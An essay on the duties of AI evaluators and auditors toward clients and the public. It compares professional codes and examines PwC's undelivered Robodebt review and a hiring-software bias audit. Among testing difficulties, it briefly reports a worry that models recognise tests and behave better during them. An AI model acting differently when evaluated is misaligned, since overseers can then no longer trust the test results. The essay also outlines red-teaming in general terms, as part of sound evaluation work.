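# The professional duties of evaluators who report AI safety failures to paying clients

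## Who evaluates AI systems, who pays, and what professional codes require

Evaluators are people and organisations that test or audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems and report what those systems do. They look for faults that could hurt someone, such as a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, hiring software that marks down applicants of one race, or an automated agent that deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Almost all evaluators depend on the organisation whose system they examine, because it pays them or gives them access that the public does not have. That organisation is their client, whether or not it pays them.

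This arrangement creates a conflict of duties. The client commissions the evaluator's work and wants it kept confidential, but a serious danger found during that work mostly threatens users and other people the system affects, who are not party to the contract and usually don't know that a test took place. The evaluator can serve both the client and these people as long as the client repairs the fault. But when the client doubts the result, delays the repair or releases the system anyway, the evaluator has information that could protect them and has promised not to share it.

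More evaluators are likely to face this problem soon. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary commitment to work with an independent outsider who would assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators told NPR that no common standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports must include.

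### Testing, red-teaming and auditing

Capability testing measures what a system can do. Evaluators give it questions or tasks in fields such as biology or computer hacking and score the results. If a model is very capable in a dangerous field, its developer may add safeguards that make it decline certain requests from the general public.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of red-teamers, traces the practice to the military, where a "red team" played the enemy to expose holes in plans, and describes its later spread to computer security. A red-teamer might spend days rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. One success proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it will.

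An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated claims or a standard, and ends in an opinion. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) began assessing how well companies manage the risks of a particular AI product. It measures them against two published frameworks and certifies those that pass, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Readers rely on an audit opinion as a verdict, whereas they expect a red-team report to be an incomplete list of faults. An auditor who leaves out a known serious fault therefore misleads them, even if every sentence in the report is true.

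The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that build the most advanced AI models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three services that members buy or consider buying from outside evaluators, each for a different purpose. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own tests by rerunning them, reviewing their design, or examining the argument that the results show the model is safe. In robustness, the evaluator applies different methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. In supplementation, the evaluator provides expertise or extra staff to the developer's own team.

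These services give evaluators very different views of the same system. A biologist who joins for two weeks to write test questions may never see the safety argument that draws on the answers. The scope, meaning the systems, questions and period the evaluator has agreed to examine, can therefore leave out what worries the evaluator most. A code of ethics could help evaluators decide whether to report a danger outside that scope.

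### Evaluators and their clients

Some evaluators are on the client's staff. They know the system best but also have the most to lose, since the client pays their salaries. Paid contractors have other customers but want to be hired again. Other outsiders charge nothing but depend on the client for privileged access, such as an early look at an unreleased model. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI companies' computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR reported that METR otherwise takes no payment from AI companies. Since 2026, some outsiders have also worked inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, with access to staff and internal systems.

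Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Of the 15 whose employers they describe, six worked inside technology companies, five did research at universities, two belonged to independent red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience, and the average age was 26. The sample is small, and some participants recruited others, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Still, if many testers are this new to the job, a code that relies on one tester to confront a client's senior managers would be hard for many of them to follow.

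The client may be the developer that built the model or a business that deploys someone else's model, such as a bank that uses one for the chat on its website. BSI's new performance test for applications built on language models is for the second kind of client. It examines the finished product with the business's own data, instructions and safeguards in place, because those can change how the model behaves.

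What a client can do about a finding depends on whether it develops the model or deploys it. A developer can retrain the model or hold back a release. A deploying business usually cannot retrain the model, but it can rewrite its instructions, add a filter, restrict the product or switch it off. If the fault lies in the underlying model, every other business that uses the model probably has it too. Only the developer can repair it for all of them, but when the client is a deploying business, a confidentiality clause written to protect that client's data may also stop the evaluator from telling the developer about the fault.

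### From a test result to a decision

A finding is a documented failure, with the conditions under which it occurs and the evidence for it. Typically, an evaluator notices something odd, tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes it up. A contact at the client reads the report and passes it, or a summary, to someone with authority over the product. That person decides whether to repair the fault, restrict the system, postpone the release or accept the risk. Some version of the finding may later reach the public.

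Evaluators miss many dangers because they run out of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the company's Astra model before its release, but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, NPR reported, so readers can at least give the result less weight. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing nonprofit, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them.

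Evaluators may find it hard to show anyone else a failure they have found. Language models do not give the same answer every time, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that repeat tests can reveal a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. Answers also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how random they are. A product manager who tries the same request once and gets a harmless answer may conclude that the evaluator raised a false alarm. Evaluators can guard against this by recording the exact wording, the model version, the settings, how many attempts they made, and how many produced the failure.

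Summaries can also leave a board unaware of a serious failure without anyone lying. An evaluator might report that a model recommended a dangerous dose in 7 of 50 conversations. This might become "occasional inaccuracies on medical topics" in the executive summary and "medical: minor issues" on the slide for the board.

Ren and colleagues write that resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" within organisations make red-teaming less effective. Earlier research that they review describes similar problems for staff who work on AI ethics: launch dates take priority, managers want numbers that are hard to produce for ethical concerns, and reorganisations break up the working relationships that staff would use to pass on a warning. Under those conditions, people who raise concerns bear the risk themselves. Companies also have a reason to keep red-team results private, since publishing them can hurt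 their reputation.

The usual remedy for a stalled finding is to escalate it to someone with more authority. Escalating within the client's organization need not break confidentiality, though going outside it may. An evaluator can agree with the client on a second and third internal contact before the work begins.

An evaluator's finding may appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. System cards often mention evaluation results but can give little detail about how the testers reached them. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites.

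At every stage, the client decides what happens to the system, and the evaluator's duty is to inform. The professional codes differ on whom a professional must inform, what triggers the duty, and what happens to someone who keeps quiet.

### Codes for computing, engineering and programme evaluation

The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), an international society for people who work in computing, fits AI evaluation most closely. It is addressed to all computing professionals, but only members must commit to it. Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, creates an obligation to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". This threshold is low, since signs of possible harm are enough. The wording on whistleblowing is weaker, since it only "may be necessary" if leaders do nothing about the risk. Under the same principle, professionals should assess the situation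 before they report, because careless reporting can itself do harm.

Principle 2.5 requires computing professionals to give objective and credible evaluations to employers, employees, clients, users and the public, and to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its operators should reassess it often or not deploy it. Researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how AI systems behave in the real world, so this condition seems to cover most advanced models now in use. Professionals must also tell "appropriate parties" about any issue that might result in major risk, but the code does not specify who those parties are. An evaluator who has told only the client's project manager could therefore claim to have complied.

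Under Principle 1.7, professionals should protect client data and trade secrets unless the information is evidence that someone has violated the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself. Even then, they may disclose it only to appropriate authorities. The text can be read either way on whether this exception applies when an AI evaluator's client legally releases a model it knows to be dangerous. The release arguably violates Principle 1.2, which would make the test results evidence of a violation. On a stricter reading, the code governs only the conduct of computing professionals, so a company's business decision cannot violate it.

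An ACM committee judges complaints against members. Under ACM's 2022 enforcement procedures, the penalties include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from ACM publications, suspension and expulsion. No ACM penalty stops anyone from working as an evaluator, and a publication ban that could hurt an academic would mean little to a contractor who sells red-teaming to banks.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. Its most relevant rule applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property. The engineer must then notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". This is stronger than ACM's language on whistleblowing because it is an instruction, but it applies in fewer cases.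 A client who never replies to a report has not obviously overruled anyone, and a chatbot that discriminates or deepens a user's delusions does not always endanger life or property.

Under other NSPE rules, engineers must include all relevant information in their reports and must not leave out a material fact. If a client insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

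The NSPE code forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. A later clause repeats the ban for confidential business and technical information and has no stated exception. In Case 89-7, the society's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer who knew of safety violations but told no third party because of a confidentiality agreement with the client. According to NSPE, the board weighed the duty of loyalty to the client against the duty to the public and found that the silence was unethical and that the engineer should have reported the violations to the public authorities.

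That ruling comes closer than any other to the position of an AI evaluator with a reluctant client. But it rests on the client having violated safety rules and on there being public authorities to receive a report, and evaluators often lack these conditions. An evaluator who discovers that a chatbot encourages self-harm may find no specific rule against it and no office that handles such reports.

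The NSPE code applies to engineers as individuals, including those who work for corporations, and its text specifies no sanctions. State boards that register engineers can have their own conduct rules, but testing a language model doesn't require registration as an engineer.

The American Evaluation Association serves people who evaluate programmes and policies, mostly outside computing. Its *Guiding Principles For Evaluators*, last updated in 2025, set the widest audience for findings of the three codes. They say evaluators should share findings and limitations with everyone who has an interest in the evaluation, expressly including the people affected by what is being evaluated. For an AI evaluator, that would mean sharing them with users routinely, not only in an emergency. The principles also say evaluators should disclose who paid for the work.

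Under the principles, evaluators should share data and findings only in ways "consistent with confidentiality agreements", so a client with a strict contract can cancel most of the duty. Evaluators should also speak up about procedures that could produce misleading conclusions, consult colleagues if the problem persists, and decline the evaluation if it still compromises the findings. These steps protect the integrity of the evaluation, but an evaluator who declines quietly does not warn anyone about the problem. The association adds that its detailed principles are not rules on which anyone could base a sanction. The current text mentions artificial intelligence only as a tool that evaluators use.

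### The firmer duties of accountants

Accountants have faced a similar conflict for much longer. A company pays its auditor, but investors rely on the auditor's opinion. After the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat in the early 2000s, regulators and others objected that confidentiality was delaying reports to public authorities, and that auditors who came across wrongdoing simply resigned. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an ethics code for the profession worldwide, spent six years developing rules in response, according to its *Post-Implementation Review* (2026). The rules took effect in July 2017, and the board was reviewing them in 2026.

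An accountant has to respond when a client has broken the law or is suspected of doing so. Fraud and bribery count, as do breaches of data protection law and public health and safety law if compliance is fundamental to the client's business. The accountant first has to understand what happened and discuss it with suitable managers or the people who oversee them. The accountant then advises the client to repair or limit the damage, prevent any breach that has not yet happened, and inform the authorities where the law or the public interest requires it. After judging the client's response, the accountant decides whether the public interest calls for more. This can mean going to an authority directly or withdrawing from the engagement, though resigning does not replace the other steps.

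Even here, the accountant is allowed, but not required, to report the breach directly to an authority if there is reason to believe it involves substantial harm. The board's examples include products that endanger public health or safety. Before reporting, the accountant should consider whether any authority is able to act, whether the law offers credible protection against lawsuits and retaliation, and whether anyone would be in physical danger.

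IESBA is much clearer about confidentiality than ACM or NSPE. It does not treat disclosure to an appropriate authority as a breach of the accountant's duty of confidentiality, provided that the accountant acts in good faith. Secrecy required by law still takes precedence, but IESBA's staff accept in their guidance, *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2019), that an accountant may break a negotiated confidentiality clause to make such a disclosure. Whether a court would protect the accountant depends on the country, and the staff recommend getting legal advice first. They also recommend including a sentence in the contract that makes confidentiality subject to the accountant's duties under the code. AI evaluators could include a similar sentence in their contracts if they had a code for it to refer to.

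The rules apply to all professional accountants, with heavier duties for auditors. They also apply to firms, which must ensure that everyone who provides professional services to their clients complies, including consultants who are not accountants. The rules therefore cover a machine-learning specialist who tests a client's AI system for an accountancy firm, but not one who does the same work for a company that only tests AI systems. The rules do not require anyone to look for illegal acts or to know more law than the engagement requires. Enforcement depends on the national bodies that adopt the code.

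American law is stricter still with firms that audit publicly traded companies. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and the current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. If a registered accounting firm becomes aware during an audit of information indicating that an illegal act has or may have occurred, it must determine whether the act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the firm must then inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, also knows.

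If nothing happens, a second stage can follow. It requires three conditions:

- The illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements.
- Senior management has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made it do so.
- The auditor can reasonably expect this failure to justify a departure from the standard audit report, or resignation.

The auditor must then report directly to the board, which starts a series of deadlines counted in business days. If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the securities markets, and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the Commission by the end of Wednesday, whether or not it resigns. The statute therefore bars auditors from resigning without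 reporting what they found, the habit that worried the critics after Enron.

Client confidentiality does not excuse the firm from making this report, and no private party can hold the firm liable for any finding, conclusion or statement in it. If a firm wilfully fails to report, the Commission can impose a civil penalty after a hearing. The auditor has a named recipient, a deadline and legal protection, and so has much less to decide than an engineer who must identify "such other authority as may be appropriate".

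Section 10A's reporting duty is precise but narrow. It covers only illegal acts, and it requires disclosure outside the company only if the act is material to the accounts. A product that endangers its users but is legal does not trigger the duty, and an illegal defect with little financial effect is reported only to the audit committee. Because Section 10A is designed to protect investors, an AI version would need a different definition of what counts as serious.

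The rules on auditors' conduct are also becoming more specific. On 15 December 2026, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, will replace older ethics rules with a standard called EI 1000. Under the new standard, the board expects auditors to resist improper pressure from management and to report and document unresolved disagreements, according to The Trusted Professional's *New PCAOB Ethics Standard Could Change Auditor Malpractice Cases*.

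### Why most AI evaluators fall outside these rules

None of these rules was written for people who test AI systems, and a person can spend a whole career in the field without being bound by any of them. ACM membership is optional. AI testers need no engineering licence, and few would think of joining an association for programme evaluators. The accountancy rules apply only to accountants and their firms, and Section 10A covers only audits of financial statements.

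Hardly any law requires the most advanced models to be evaluated, so evaluators' duties do not come from a legal requirement either. NPR found no law that obliges developers of these models to use outside evaluators, though the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers do so. The Act does require outside assessment before some high-risk products, including certain biometric systems, can be sold. But Biometric Update reported that the European Union has postponed the requirements for these products from August 2026 to December 2027.

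Without a binding professional code, an evaluator's duties depend on the contract and whatever the general law says about disclosure against a client's wishes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over the contract's terms. If a binding code barred members of the profession from signing gagging clauses, an evaluator could cite it when refusing one. Otherwise, refusal is a personal preference, and the client can look for another evaluator who will sign.

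No organisation appears to have adopted a code of ethics specifically for AI assurance in 2025 or 2026, though related standards and codes exist. AEF-1, the standard behind SecureBio's disclosure, covers the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. In March 2026 ISC2, a nonprofit organisation for cybersecurity professionals, introduced a global code of conduct (Milburn, 2026, *ISC2 launch a global code of conduct for cybersecurity professionals*). This code may well apply to red-teamers who came to AI from computer security, but it was written for cybersecurity work.

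Britain is trying to write a professional code for AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised a voluntary code in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. DSIT's consortium, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, started work in June 2026. Its goals for the first year include the code and a registration process. In September 2026, the industry association techUK reported in *One year on* that the work was still under way and that the sector had no professional body to set and uphold standards. According to BCS, around 12,500 people worked in British AI assurance in 2024. The consortium thinks practitioners will probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. Because the code will be voluntary, evaluators who don't want to follow it can stay off the register and keep working.

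## PwC's undelivered review of Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used tax records to calculate supposed overpayments of welfare benefits and demanded repayment. It used simple automation, not machine learning. AI evaluators can still learn from it because public inquiries documented in unusual detail how a consultant's criticism of an automated system went into a report that was never delivered, while the system ran for two more years.

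The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid out benefits, ran the scheme and in 2017 hired PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, to review it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which had legal powers to demand evidence, examined what happened to that review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission went over the same events with new testimony in *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) and reached a different conclusion about who had stopped the report.

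### How averaging created false debts

Australians on income support had to declare their earnings, and the law based each fortnight's payment on their actual earnings in that fortnight. DHS could compare these declarations with the totals that employers gave to the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an investigation, in which officials contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, recipients had to go online and explain the mismatch themselves. If they didn't respond, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their actual earnings. The Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes these steps.

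In a simplified, invented example of the error, a woman is out of work for the first half of the year, correctly declares no income, and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $200 a fortnight, but she earned nothing while she was claiming, so she owes nothing. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, as if she had earned $1,000 in each, so the system calculates that each of her 13 payments should have been $400 lower. It bills her for $5,200, and a 10% penalty raises this to $5,720.

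The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. The package could save that much only if officials stayed out of most cases. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. In DHS's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Royal Commission concluded that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to end in probably inaccurate debts.

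The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government charged them with debts under the scheme. Neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole in response to those deaths.

### What DHS hired PwC to examine

By January 2017 the scheme was a public scandal, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had opened an inquiry. On 31 January Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS, its most senior official, telephoned Terrence Weber, a partner at PwC, about an outside review. The two organisations agreed on a fee of $853,859 before tax. PwC would bill half after mapping the existing process and half after completing an implementation plan. The order also required PwC to deliver a written report, with an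 estimated duration of about eight weeks for the work.

The scope of PwC's review left out the scheme's worst fault, because it did not include checking whether averaging produced accurate debts. PwC's plan did include a question about the legal basis for the department's rules. Both the department and PwC had helped to narrow the scope. A DHS official asked PwC to remove references to debt from the proposal. Shane West, the partner in charge of delivering the work, later explained that PwC was not going to examine debt collection. After a newspaper article about the scandal circulated among the PwC team, a colleague wrote that it was "critical that the scope of work is tight".

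### How the report became a slide presentation

PwC's staff worked in DHS's offices, close to Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary who supervised the project. In March, Golightly wanted to know how DHS could recover more money within weeks. PwC then began helping to run the system it was reviewing. It helped develop new criteria for selecting people who were more likely to owe money, and supplied a project manager to carry out short-term changes.

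In April, Golightly went through PwC's draft presentation slide by slide and asked for extensive revisions. She suggested adding a clear statement that using an online system was the right approach, if that was PwC's view. Weber agreed 13 minutes later. PwC presented the slides to Campbell and the minister's chief of staff on 19 April. Nine days later, West asked Weber how far they were "selling the message of Malisa in particular versus presenting our analysis and views". West also doubted that DHS would make the changes the scheme needed. PwC nevertheless presented the slides to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May.

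Meanwhile PwC was writing the full report. On 4 May it gave a printed draft to Jason McNamara, the official who managed the work for DHS. By 30 May the draft was 106 pages long. DHS had told PwC to title it "Integrity Modernisation Implementation Strategy", and West had begun calling it the "non-report".

In the executive summary, PwC called the intent of the government's measures sound but wrote that their implementation needed a redesign and the savings forecast a "robust revision". It added that DHS could improve the current system and keep using it in the meantime. The Royal Commission drew harsher conclusions from the draft, finding that the scheme would not deliver its projected savings, that a significant percentage of its debts were inaccurate, and that it had failed. The speaker in *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a Department of Social Services transcript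 from Parliament, put the error rate in the draft at 27% or more. None of the seven main points that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes from PwC's summary mentions wrong debts. An official who read only those points would have learned that the project was in trouble, but not that it was billing people for money they did not owe.

PwC never delivered a final version of the report. On 5 June DHS asked for the last invoice, and two days later PwC billed it for an "implementation roadmap" and an "implementation strategy", which was by then the name of the missing report. DHS paid in full. In late May DHS had also given PwC a second order, for help with implementation, so the firm had new work to protect when the report went undelivered.

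### Two inquiries and two explanations

The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped the report because its details would damage the department's reputation and her own. In an initially sealed chapter, it added that she wanted to prevent the Ombudsman from discovering that the scheme was unlawful. That motive fits poorly with the timing, since the Ombudsman had finished investigating in April and concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

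One PwC witness had heard from a colleague that Weber had spoken to Campbell and that DHS did not need a report. Weber could not remember such a conversation but accepted it was possible. West said he had not discussed it with anyone at DHS. At a hearing in February 2023, Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes said that West's evidence "challenges credulity" and suggested that the department had given PwC "a nod and a wink", according to InDaily's *nod and a wink to bury negative robodebt report* (2023). She also called the firm's approach to its contract "very laissez faire".

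The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Golightly had probably decided that the report should not be delivered and told PwC, without involving Campbell, and that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It noted that Golightly had supervised the work, tried to skew its results, and was responsible for the contract. Campbell had sworn that she never knew a report was being written in addition to the slides. The evidence against Golightly is still circumstantial. Neither DHS nor PwC has a written record of why the report was not delivered, and McNamara, who might have passed on the message, could not recall doing so.

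The inquiries also disagreed about how much the slides left out. The Royal Commission thought the report far more extensive and critical than the slides. McNamara testified that it was "just like more words", and the anti-corruption investigators accepted that the slides had told the minister everything of substance. On their account, DHS feared that the report would leak or be obtained under freedom of information law, whereas the slides were confidential because they were attached to a Cabinet submission. This explanation rests largely on the testimony of McNamara, one of the officials involved. If it is right, the minister knew about the faults, and confidentiality hid them from the people who might have forced him to act.

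Crikey (2023) reported that PwC promised in July 2023 to repay the full $853,859, about 0.03% of its annual revenue, and parted ways with a partner who had given evidence.

It is hard to say whether a finished report would have ended Robodebt. PwC had not tested averaging or recommended stopping the scheme, and the minister who saw the slides let it continue. But when the Ombudsman again raised doubts about the legality of averaging in 2018, officials deflected these doubts with reassurances. A 106-page report from a firm the department had chosen would have made the doubts harder to deflect.

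### Did PwC only do what its client asked?

PwC could argue that a consultant delivers what the client asks for. This argument has some merit, since a client can usually decide that it no longer wants a report, and PwC appears to have been ready to deliver one. If the slides did contain everything important, the department lost only the detail.

But the argument depends on an instruction that PwC cannot produce. When the anti-corruption investigators demanded PwC's records, it handed over eight documents, none of which recorded a request or a decision to drop the report. Nobody amended the original order, which still called for a report, although the Royal Commission considered that dropping the report required or amounted to a change to the order.

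PwC also had to consider that its contract was with the department, not with Golightly, and that other people there wanted the report. On 16 June an official in the corporate division emailed McNamara to ask whether PwC had submitted it. McNamara later dismissed this as mischief by a rival division. Even so, an evaluator who treats one manager's wishes as the client's decision lets that manager suppress criticism of their own work. Weber could have avoided this with a short email to Campbell confirming that DHS did not want the report. If Campbell's testimony is true, that email would also have been the first she had heard of it.

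The people receiving the bills were not PwC's clients and had no say in what it delivered. The professional codes recognise duties to the public, but it is unclear whether any of them would have required PwC to act. The international accountancy rules on clients who break the law took effect only in July 2017, a month after the last invoice, and PwC's task did not include deciding whether averaging was legal. PwC's failure was to let the matter drop when it had a serious finding, a nearly complete report and a contract to deliver it, rather than to conceal a known crime.

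### Finishing the report and recording why not

An evaluator should finish a report that contains a serious finding, even if the client has lost interest. A draft is easy to disown because the client can say that nobody had checked the figures and the evaluator can say that its views were still changing, so neither has to address the finding.

If the client cancels the report anyway, the evaluator should record who cancelled it, when, and what findings it would have contained. PwC could have done this in a three-sentence message: "DHS told us today that it does not need the report. Our draft of 30 May shows that a significant percentage of debts are wrong. Please confirm that you have read that part and do not want a final version." The client still makes the decision, but somebody has to make it openly. An official who is reluctant to do that may well agree to receive the report instead.

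DHS's own lawyers had left a warning unfinished a few months earlier. In January 2017 they drafted advice on averaging, and one version recommended consulting the Australian Government Solicitor, which gives departments outside legal advice, but a later version dropped the recommendation. One of the lawyers testified that they could not seek outside advice unless the business area, their internal "client", asked for it. When the department's chief counsel recommended an outside review of the whole process, Golightly in effect turned it down. Like PwC, the lawyers could explain their unfinished work by pointing to what their client had or had not asked for.

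The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the department either have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it or document its decision not to, with reasons. AI evaluators could put the same rule in their contracts, but three months is too long for a model that will be released in two weeks. A deadline of a few working days would suit a serious finding better.

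### Why clients avoid written findings

A written finding proves that the client knew about a danger. Suppose a red-teamer reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 12 of 40 test conversations, and the company releases it anyway. If a user later dies, that report will be one of the documents the family's lawyers most want. Without it, the company can say it did not foresee the problem. Clients also worry about leaks, regulators and journalists. Government departments have to consider freedom of information requests as well. These risks give a cautious manager a reason to ask for a phone call instead of a report, or to avoid commissioning the test.

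Golightly's emails show this kind of caution. On 21 January 2017, when people affected by Robodebt were considering a class action, she wrote that DHS might need legal advice very quickly, but that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by asking outsiders for it.

Companies can reduce the risk by testing under legal privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. The details differ between countries, but privilege can often cover an expert's report if a lawyer needs it to give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. So the company's law firm hires the red team and receives its reports.

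The case for this arrangement is that it makes people more candid. Evaluators can write that a product is dangerous without softening the wording in case a jury later reads it, and engineers can admit that they don't know how to fix it. Some companies would probably not allow the most searching tests without it. Cabinet confidentiality may have had a similar effect in Australia. If McNamara is right, the minister received the full numbers because DHS expected the slides to stay secret.

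But legal privilege can also keep a result from the people who need it. The privilege belongs to the client, so the evaluator cannot waive it, however serious the danger. The evaluator's contact is now a lawyer, whose job is to protect the company and who may limit copies because wide circulation can weaken the claim to privilege. The engineers who could repair the fault may then receive only a vague summary, or nothing. An evaluator who warns someone outside the company risks breaching privilege as well as confidentiality.

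Privilege generally protects communications, not the underlying facts. If a chatbot encourages self-harm, another tester can discover this independently, and a court may be able to question the company's staff about what they knew. Routine testing that the company would have done anyway is not necessarily protected just because a lawyer's name is on the contract. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that the label "Cabinet document" should no longer be enough to justify secrecy. Officials would need to show a specific public interest in withholding each document or part of it.

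Evaluators who accept work under legal privilege can separate the legal questions from the technical ones before they start. The lawyers can keep their analysis of the company's liability confidential, while a factual report of the test conditions and the number of failures goes to a named engineer with authority to delay the release. If the client refuses to let any engineer see the results, the evaluator knows before testing starts that a serious finding may never reach anyone who can fix the problem, and can still turn down the job.

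## Bias audits of hiring software for vendors and employers

PwC's client kept a critical report from the public, but a client with a favourable report wants to publicise it and may claim more than the evaluator checked. Vendors of hiring software are especially likely to overstate the findings, because employers and job applicants want to know whether a product is fair, while an auditor usually answers a much narrower question.

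In 2020 two American vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid outsiders to audit their software for bias. Both received good results, but the auditors differed greatly in how much they examined and how much control they kept over publication. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers who use certain kinds of hiring software to obtain such audits every year.

### The four-fifths rule

Both audits relied on the four-fifths rule, which American regulators set out in guidelines on employee selection in 1978. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of the men and 36 of the women pass. Dividing the lower pass rate by the higher gives 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. Because this is below 0.8, regulators may suspect that the test discriminates against women. If 40 women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.8 and the test would have met the rule.

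The rule is a convention, not a law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) explains that an employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio, and that a higher one does not rule out a discrimination claim. Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. HireVue calls a sample robust only if it has at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, so a ratio of 0.72 from 200 applicants would probably be inconclusive by its criteria.

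The ratio of two groups' pass rates can look good even when their rejection rates differ widely. If 90 of 100 men and 75 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.83, but the test rejects women two and a half times as often as men. The ratio also doesn't show whether the people who pass would be good at the job. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass about half of every group and score close to 1.0.

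Nor does the ratio reveal bias against people who belong to two groups at once, unless the auditor looks for it. Imagine 50 applicants in each row of this table:

| Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 35 | 70% |
| Black men | 15 | 30% |
| White women | 15 | 30% |
| Black women | 35 | 70% |

Half of the men and half of the women pass, so the ratio for gender is 1.0. The ratio for race is also 1.0, but Black men pass at 0.43 times the rate of white men.

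### HireVue's account of its audit

HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. More than 700 companies were using it in early 2021, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Critics had attacked its analysis of applicants' faces, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA carried out its audit in April and May 2020.

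ORCAA's audit of HireVue's hiring software covered only the ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability and communication, and ranked them. The highest-ranked went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) explicitly excludes the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict results such as sales at a particular employer, and states that the work "was not a comprehensive audit".

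ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail. It then reviewed HireVue's documents and agreed on fixes with the company. VentureBeat noted that ORCAA's report contains no analysis of the software's code or training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said the company had not limited the auditors' access, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

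ORCAA's audit led HireVue to find that its software sent videos for human scoring at different rates for different ethnic groups. The software set aside about 5% of videos because they contained too little to analyse, and minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of the status of this and other repairs and did not check them independently.

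ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also checked their accuracy, but only by testing whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychological tests would have given. An assessment could pass that check and still predict job performance poorly.

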